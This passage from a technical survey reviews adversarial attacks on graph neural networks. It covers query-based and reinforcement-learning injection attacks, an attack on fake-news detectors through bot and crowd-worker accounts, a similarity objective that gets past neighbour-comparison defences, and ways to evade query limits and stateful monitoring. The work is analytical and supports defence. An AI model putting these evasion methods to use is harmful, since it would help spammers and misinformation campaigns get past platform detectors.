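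The theorem also assumes a convex loss, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. A GNN's loss does not generally have this property, and Wang, Li and Zhou leave the non-convex case to future work. Even for convex losses, their proof has a gap. Rounding the vector to whole edges adds an error to every query of up to

$$C_L N^{3/4}\sqrt{1 + \eta/\delta}$$

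With any positive step size $\eta$, this term stays above $C_L N^{3/4}$ no matter how many queries the attacker makes. The proof shrinks it by choosing $\eta$ so that $1 + \eta/\delta = R_2/(N\sqrt T)$. With a budget of five edges on Cora, a ball of radius $\sqrt 5$ contains every allowed perturbation, and the right-hand side is about 0.0001. The step size must then be negative, which would push the vector towards higher losses. The experiments instead use a positive step size, $\eta = 100\,\delta$. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the attack to beat an agent, and the evidence for the attack has to come from the experiments.

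### Testing a new node's features one by one

Search methods can also design injected nodes. *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) is a method for an attacker with fewer fake nodes than targets. It connects a fake node to one target, flips the fake node's features one at a time, and keeps each flip that lowers the loss. This finds the features to which that target is most vulnerable. After repeating this for every target, the method groups targets with similar weaknesses, gives each group one fake node with the average of the features found for its targets, and improves those features with further queries.

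The attacker needs scores, but only has to see the targets and their direct neighbours. With $D$ features, the small citation graphs take $D$ queries for each target and another $D$ for each fake node. Wang, Hao and colleagues used four fake nodes throughout, which gives these totals:

| Graph | Targets | Total queries | Queries per target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3 | 10,031 | 3,344 | 99% |
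| Cora | 10 | 20,062 | 2,006 | 72% |
| Citeseer | 3 | 25,914 | 8,638 | 100% |
| Citeseer | 10 | 51,828 | 5,183 | 70% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 12 | 56,000 | 4,667 | 67% |
| Reddit | 12 | 21,000 | 1,750 | 15% |

On Cora and Citeseer, the attack had to make the model give each target a label chosen by the attacker, while on the two larger graphs any change of label counted as success. The attack still performed well on Cora and Citeseer with 40% of the queries.

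These counts are high enough to make reinforcement learning look reasonable. G2-SNIA also aims for chosen labels. On Citeseer, it had used about 1,100 queries per target and label when it overtook the best surrogate attack, and at least 6,500 by the end of training. An agent can reuse what it learns about words across a thousand targets, whereas Cluster Attack tests the words again for each one.

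The two results are not directly comparable. Cluster Attack often has to fool several targets with one fake node, and its budget limits nodes and edges but not features. G2-SNIA can add at most 54 words, and its success rate includes nodes that already had the chosen label. Wang, Hao and colleagues list ReWatt among earlier query-based attacks but do not test any reinforcement-learning agents.

### Direct comparisons with G2A2C

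Two later tests of injection attacks do include an agent, G2A2C in both cases. The first is Liu and colleagues' test of QUGIA under a shared query limit, mentioned earlier. QUGIA starts with a copy of the target's features, changes a fixed number of them and keeps a new combination if it lowers the loss. It also records which features have been useful so it can choose better combinations later. Starting from a copy makes the injected node resemble its neighbours, which helps against defences that ignore links between dissimilar nodes.

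The table shows average accuracy over three undefended and three defended models when the attacker injects nodes equal to 5% of the graph:

| Accuracy after attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2A2C, undefended models | 95.3% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 90.3% |
| QUGIA, undefended models | 81.5% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| G2A2C, defended models | 98.2% | 99.7% | 93.5% | 87.3% |
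| QUGIA, defended models | 81.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 76.5% |

QUGIA's lead is far larger than the variation between runs. G2A2C does almost no harm to the defended models on Cora and Citeseer, where features are binary.

The shared query limit makes this one of the fairer comparisons, but the paper puts its experimental settings in a supplement and does not explain whether the limit covers G2A2C's training. A limit that suits a search on one node may be far too low for training a policy. Part of QUGIA's lead also comes from how it divides queries among targets rather than how it searches.

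*Harnessing Unsupervised Insights* (2024) avoids the second problem by giving each target its own fake node with one edge. Its method, GCIA, first trains a network on the unlabelled graph to represent each node as a short list of numbers. Before making any queries, it designs the first fake node to move the target's representation as far as possible. After each failed query, it trains a small predictor on the scores returned so far and uses it to help design the next fake node.

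| GCN misclassification rate under GCIA | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 26.4% | 39.0% | 68.8% | 99.1% |
| After 10 queries | 43.5% | 60.3% | 91.1% | 100% |

The paper reports improvements over G2A2C of 7.9% on Cora, 10.3% on Citeseer, 11.4% on Reddit and 22.0% on Pubmed, even though it allowed G2A2C's fake nodes to have more features than average. GCIA needs at most 10,000 queries for 1,000 targets, compared with the earlier estimate of at least 100,000 for the final stretch of G2A2C's training alone.

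G2A2C overtook GCIA in one setting, against GAT on Cora with three fake nodes per target and three edges per node. G2A2C gains from both additional nodes and additional edges, while GCIA gains little from additional edges. This fits the idea that a learned policy helps with longer sequences of choices, but a single combination of model and graph is weak evidence.

GRABNEL and GCIA save queries by learning to predict the victim model's responses. They can then use these predictions to compare many candidates and submit only the most promising. A reinforcement-learning agent could do the same, since it needs queries only for its rewards. It could train on predicted rewards and query the victim model only to correct them. RL-S2V, G2A2C, G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA instead get their training rewards from the victim model, so their query costs reflect both this choice and the use of reinforcement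 learning.

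## What the agent would need from a deployed system

The number of queries is only part of what an attack requires. In most of the experiments, the attacker can also see the graph, try a change, get an answer immediately, undo the change and try again on an unchanged model. A deployed system may not allow any of this.

### What the experiments grant besides outputs

Ju and colleagues call G2A2C's setting the most challenging and practical one because the attacker has only the adjacency matrix, the node features and queries to the model. Chen and colleagues give G2-SNIA the same access, which is still a lot of information. On a social network with private friend lists, T's owner might see T's friends but not their friends. The agent's state would then leave out S2, although S2 affects T's label by changing how much S1 counts. As a result, two targets could have the same state but need different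 changes.

Even a local view can be large. If a target has 200 friends and each of those friends has 200 others, up to 40,200 accounts lie within two links of the target.

An attacker may also be unable to see the node features. The features of a citation graph are words that anyone can count, but a fraud detector might use payment histories or login times that only the operator records. G2-SNIA sets features one by one, which may not be possible with a real account, because its features follow from its behaviour and a change in behaviour could alter several of them at once.

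The training conditions are also unusually convenient for the attacker. Each episode starts from the original graph, so the attacker must be able to undo every change made in the previous one. The model's parameters stay fixed through what may be millions of queries, no other user changes the graph during training, and the model returns its output before the agent's next action. These conditions hold if the attacker can submit any graph to the model as input.

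Not every service accepts modified graphs. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a user names a node in a fixed graph and receives its predicted label, and can also see the node's direct neighbours and their features. An evasion agent could look up the target's current label but couldn't test a change.

### Queries that change a live graph

If a service does not accept modified graphs, the attacker has to change the real graph and wait for the model to process it. Each query is then an action on the platform, and its effects may persist.

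Suppose T's owner opens an account with a feature of 0.5 and links it to T. T's spam probability rises from 0.626 to 0.706, so the attempt fails. The owner then tries a second account with a feature of −1. In an experiment, the first account would have been removed, and the second would lower the probability to 0.413 and change the label. If the first account is still there, the second lowers the probability only to 0.518, and the model still labels T as spam.

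Delays matter most for agents that receive a reward at every step. If a platform updates its labels once a night, a G2-SNIA episode on Citeseer would take 54 nights, while an RL-S2V episode would take one. The attacker could attack many targets in parallel, but changes made near one target could then affect another.

Meanwhile, other people add friends and publish posts, so T's score may change for reasons unrelated to the agent's action. The owner may also retrain the model. If the new training data include the fake accounts, the evasion attack becomes partly a poisoning attack, and a policy learned on the old model may no longer work.

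A failed attempt can also have consequences beyond a reward of −1. A platform that labels T as spam might suspend the account, which would end the attack on that target. Training on many targets would be even harder. RL-S2V learned from 1,000 nodes on each citation graph, and a real attacker would need to change the links and observe the labels of a similar number of accounts, most of which would belong to other people.

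An attacker can avoid these problems by training the agent on a private surrogate model. The agent then loses the direct feedback from the victim that G2A2C and its successors rely on, and the attacker needs enough data to build a good surrogate.

### Controlled accounts in a fake-news graph

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) takes this second route. It studies detectors that classify news posts as real or fake from the accounts that share them. The graph's nodes are users and posts, and an edge connects a user to a post they have shared. A detector can rate a fake post as more credible if the accounts that share it also share a lot of real news.

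The study restricts the attacker more than most earlier experiments. The attacker can act only through accounts it controls, and those accounts can only add shares. They can't delete shares, because the platform's database might still contain a record of the deleted share. The attacker can't edit the posts either.

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the whole graph, including the features and labels of users and posts. They argue that social media data are public and that attackers can infer the rest. The attacker also knows which type of GNN the detector uses, but not its parameters, which makes this a gray-box attack.

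Real misinformation campaigns use several kinds of account, so the study has three agents, each with its own group:

| Agent | Earlier shares per account | Accounts on Politifact / Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bots | 1 | 100 / 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborgs (partly automated accounts) | More than 10 | 50 / 500 | 3 |
| Crowd workers (paid people) | More than 20, all of real news | 20 / 100 | 5 |

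Verdicts from the fact-checking sources Politifact and Gossipcop supply the labels for two Twitter datasets. The Politifact graph has 276,277 users and 581 posts, and the Gossipcop graph has 565,660 users and 10,333 posts. If every account uses its full allowance, the attacker adds 350 shares to the about 1.1 million in the Politifact graph and 3,000 to the about 3.1 million in the Gossipcop graph.

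With several agents, the decision process becomes a Markov game, which generalizes an MDP by giving each agent its own actions and making the next state depend on all of them. Here the three agents cooperate. They observe the same graph, and a central controller combines their actions in fixed proportions. Each agent learns its own Q-function, using code adapted from RL-S2V. After all three have used their budgets, each receives +1 for every target post the model misclassifies and −1 for every one it classifies correctly.

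The model that supplies this reward is a surrogate. Wang and colleagues trained a GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model, which combines a node's own representation with a summary of its neighbours. The three classified between 80% and 88% of posts correctly. The reported success rates are for attacks on these same models, so the agents in effect had unlimited queries to the model they were attacking, with label-only feedback. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the attack would transfer to a platform's own detector, even one with the same architecture.

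The main experiment uses indirect attacks, which Wang and colleagues consider harder to detect. An account that has already shared the target post shares other posts, and so changes the target's surroundings without a new link to the target itself. The table shows the share of fake target posts that the model misclassified afterwards, averaged over five runs:

| Success rate against GAT / GCN / GraphSAGE | Politifact | Gossipcop |
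|---|---|---|
| Random shares by controlled accounts | 14 / 45 / 13% | 6 / 28 / 25% |
| New accounts linked to the targets | 12 / 48 / 14% | 12 / 32 / 22% |
| Bots only | 17 / 82 / 16% | 14 / 45 / 23% |
| Cyborgs only | 15 / 91 / 18% | 18 / 52 / 32% |
| Crowd workers only | 8 / 86 / 13% | 16 / 42 / 28% |
| All three agents | 33 / 92 / 28% | 21 / 64 / 36% |

The agents clearly learned something about attacking the GCN. Against GAT and GraphSAGE, even the combined attack failed on at least 64% of the fake posts. The study doesn't report a misclassification rate for the targets before the attack, so random sharing is the best available baseline.

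The benefit of using several agents varies. On Politifact, the combined attack nearly doubles the best single agent's success rate against GAT, but adds only one percentage point against the GCN. If each agent keeps its own budget, the combined attack uses more accounts and shares than any single agent, which could explain part of its lead. When the targets are real Politifact posts, the three agents fool the GCN on 31% of them, while adding new accounts without any learning fools it on 38%.

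Some details are unclear. An indirect attack requires an account that has already shared the target post, but the crowd workers have shared only real news, so they could not attack a fake post indirectly. The formal action set also contains only links to target posts, which would be direct attacks. Wang and colleagues report that the attack on GAT succeeded for 33% of fake Politifact posts near the decision boundary and 18% of the others. The overall rate in the table is also 33%, which is possible only if nearly all the targets were near the boundary.

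In a further experiment, the attack worked worst on the most widely shared posts, where a wrong label would probably do the most harm. With crowd workers only, the success rate against the GCN on Politifact fell from 30% for fake posts with fewer than 10 shares to 6% for those with at least 100. On Gossipcop it fell from 22% to 2%. The pattern was the same for GAT and GraphSAGE.

Direct attacks, in which controlled accounts share the target, worked better than indirect ones against GAT but worse against GCN and GraphSAGE. Since no model resisted every attack, Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms use several different detectors. They also advise monitoring the wider activity of accounts that share a suspicious post, including accounts with a good record.

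### Defences that compare neighbours

Injected nodes give a defender something to look for. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, argue that the freedom to design a new node makes injection more harmful than changing existing edges, but also easier to counter. They measure how well a node $u$ fits in with its neighbours:

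$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathcal N(u)} \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\ X_u\Big)$$

The sum is a weighted combination of the neighbours' features, and sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine. Cosine similarity is 1 for feature vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for those that point in opposite directions. If two documents contain 18 words each, their similarity is 0.5 when they share nine words and 0 when they share none.

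Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified GNN without nonlinear steps, the best injection attack can do at least as much damage as the best attack on existing edges and features, without a larger budget. The proof starts from an attack that links the target to another node. An attacker can instead inject a node between the two, with features that have the same effect on the target's prediction, and then adjust those features to do more damage. Each adjustment makes the new node less similar to the target.

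A defender can exploit this by removing links between dissimilar nodes before the model combines their features. Chen and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, including features that depend only on a node's class, this defence makes such an injection attack no more harmful than the edge additions it started from. GNNGuard is a practical defence of this kind.

The attacker can respond by making the new nodes fit in. Chen and colleagues subtract a similarity term from the loss that the attacker minimises:

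$$\min\ \mathcal L_{atk} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|V_{atk}|} \sum_{u \in V_{atk}} h_u$$

$V_{atk}$ is the set of injected nodes, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on similarity. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). They added it to several gradient-based attacks that use a GCN as a surrogate, and tested these against models that the attacker could not inspect. The table shows the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence. Computers is a graph of products that people buy together:

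| Accuracy of the best similarity-based defence | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 74.9% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 74.7% | 84.9% | 68.2% |
| PGD with HAO | 52.6% | 69.1% | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 64.5% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0% | 60.9% | 74.8% | 49.4% |
| Model that ignores all links | 61.8% | 65.6% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

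Attacks without HAO hardly affect the defended models on Cora and Citeseer. When TDGIA uses HAO, it lowers accuracy on all four graphs below that of a model that doesn't use the graph. Testing only unconstrained attacks would therefore greatly overstate how well the defenses work.

Chen and colleagues also tested stronger defences that combined robust models with layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network on a similar scale) and adversarial training (which exposes a model to attacks while it learns). Across the four graphs, the most effective attack lowered the accuracy of the best combination by only 5 to 12 percentage points. HAO also makes attacks weaker against undefended models. Averaged over all the models tested, adding it to TDGIA lowered accuracy on Cora only from 66.9% to 65.2%.

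A defence that compares neighbours can help the attacker when a target already looks unlike its real friends. In the five-account network, T's feature is −0.3 and S1's is 1. With a single feature, cosine similarity depends only on whether the signs match, so a defence that removes links with negative similarity would cut T off from S1 but keep its link to a fake account with a feature of −1. T's spam probability would then fall to 0.214, compared with 0.413 without the defence. Using only one feature exaggerates the effect, but a spammer who writes carefully to look genuine could cause the same problem in a larger network.

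None of these results comes from a reinforcement-learning agent. Chen and colleagues left RL-S2V and NIPA for future work, and Ju and colleagues tested G2A2C only on undefended models. The comparison with QUGIA did test G2A2C against three defended models. The defences stopped almost all of its attacks on Cora and Citeseer, but on Pubmed G2A2C did slightly more damage to the defended models than to the undefended ones.

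An agent that queries a defended model might learn to get around the defence without knowing what it is, because the defence affects the reward. But learning could be slow. If the defence removes the new node's only link, the model's output stays the same whatever features the agent chooses. A reward based on the change in loss is then always zero, so it gives the agent no information about which features would bring the node closer to acceptance. An attacker who expected a similarity-based defence could add $h_u$ to the reward. TEANI's similarity penalty has much the same purpose, but its main experiment did not test the penalty against a defence.

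### Tuned models and well-connected targets

The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which draws on more than 453,000 training and attack runs, is the broadest recent test of how much such results depend on the experimental setup. Six of its seven attacks use surrogate models, and the seventh is the simple L1D-RND rule. All seven change the existing graph rather than inject nodes, and none uses a reinforcement-learning agent. The results can therefore inform expectations about the agents but can't be used to rank them.

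Tuning the victim models on validation data generally made them more vulnerable than models with fixed settings on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes made them more robust on Pubmed. Tuning changed the misclassification rate by 15% on average for one attack on one type of GNN in the poisoning setting. This is enough to reverse many of the smaller differences between agents in the earlier comparisons.

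The choice of targets has an even clearer effect. In poisoning tests on the three citation graphs, the attacks made undefended models mislabel between 5% and 28% of the nodes with the most links, and far more of the nodes with few links. When the attacks changed features instead of edges, they succeeded on 95% of nodes with few links and 12% of nodes with many. The fake-news study also found that widely shared posts were harder to attack. Real networks often have many more links per node than Cora, so results on citation graphs probably overstate the danger to a typical account on a large platform.

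GNNGuard was the best defence on the citation graphs. With one changed edge, the seven attacks had an average misclassification rate of 5% in the evasion setting. L1D-RND, which had looked weak against undefended models, was the most effective attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on defended models.

On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often differ in class, every attack on GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of zero because GNNGuard had removed all the edges. Removing them kept edge changes from affecting its predictions but also discarded whatever information the links contained.

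Many of the attacks scaled poorly. On a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, only three attacks and two undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit. Wang and colleagues report that their agents' search took a lot of computation on the Gossipcop graph, which has more than three times as many nodes. Ngo and colleagues' graphs are all static, so their benchmark does not cover the delays and persistent changes of a live network either.

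### Limiting and monitoring queries

An operator can also restrict what a query reveals. If a service returns only labels, G2A2C, G2-SNIA, TEANI and TIRBA lose the scores they use to calculate their rewards. Rounding the scores would have a milder effect. In the five-account network, a service that rounds to one decimal place would give T a spam probability of 0.6 with or without the edge S1–G1, so the agent would get no reward for adding it.

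Such restrictions would not stop every attack. RL-S2V and the agents in the fake-news study can learn from labels alone, and exhaustive search also needs only labels. Many of the more efficient search methods, including GRABNEL and QUGIA, need scores, so hiding scores would not specifically disadvantage reinforcement learning.

A limit on queries would slow G2-SNIA much more than GCIA. If each account were limited to 1,000 queries a day, the 6.6 million queries that G2-SNIA needed on Citeseer to overtake the best surrogate attack would take 18 years from one account. GCIA needs at most 10 queries per target, so it could attack 100 targets a day under the same limit. An attacker with 100 accounts could cut the 18 years to 66 days, unless the operator recognised that the accounts were linked.

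Stateful detection keeps a record of earlier queries and checks it for sequences that suggest an attack. Training an agent could leave a conspicuous record, because the graphs within an episode are nearly identical. In a G2-SNIA episode, for instance, each graph differs from the one before by a single word on a single node. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) considers attackers who hide such sequences by mixing in harmless queries or by spreading the attack over several accounts. A detector may then see only part of the sequence. The paper describes this problem for machine-learning models in general.

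ATOM monitors queries to GNNs for model extraction rather than evasion. In model extraction, a user collects enough of the model's answers to train a copy, which an attacker could later use as a surrogate for evasion. For each query, ATOM combines the features around the requested node with a measure of how densely connected that part of the graph is. A recurrent network processes these values one query at a time to track how they change. A policy trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then classifies the user as legitimate or an attacker.

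On Cora, ATOM identified 94% of the simulated attackers. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flagged users who are attackers, was 86.9, so about 81% of the flagged users were attackers. If half the users in the test were attackers, ATOM also flagged about 22% of the legitimate ones. On a service where one user in 1,000 is an attacker, only about one in 235 flagged users would be an attacker. An operator could hardly ban people on that basis, although a flag might justify a lower query limit or a closer look.

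After the first quarter of each query sequence, ATOM also did no better than the other detectors, and it pulled ahead only as more queries arrived. A long training run would give a monitor many queries to analyze, but a search that succeeds within 10 queries might finish before the monitor had enough data to detect it.

Cheng and colleagues used simulated queries because little real data is available, and they left attackers who coordinate several accounts for future work. They did not test evasion attacks or reinforcement-learning attackers. An extraction attacker queries many different nodes to learn the model's overall behaviour, whereas an evasion agent queries the same target repeatedly while making small changes to the graph around it. A monitor trained on the first pattern might miss the second, and ATOM's input cannot represent a modified graph.
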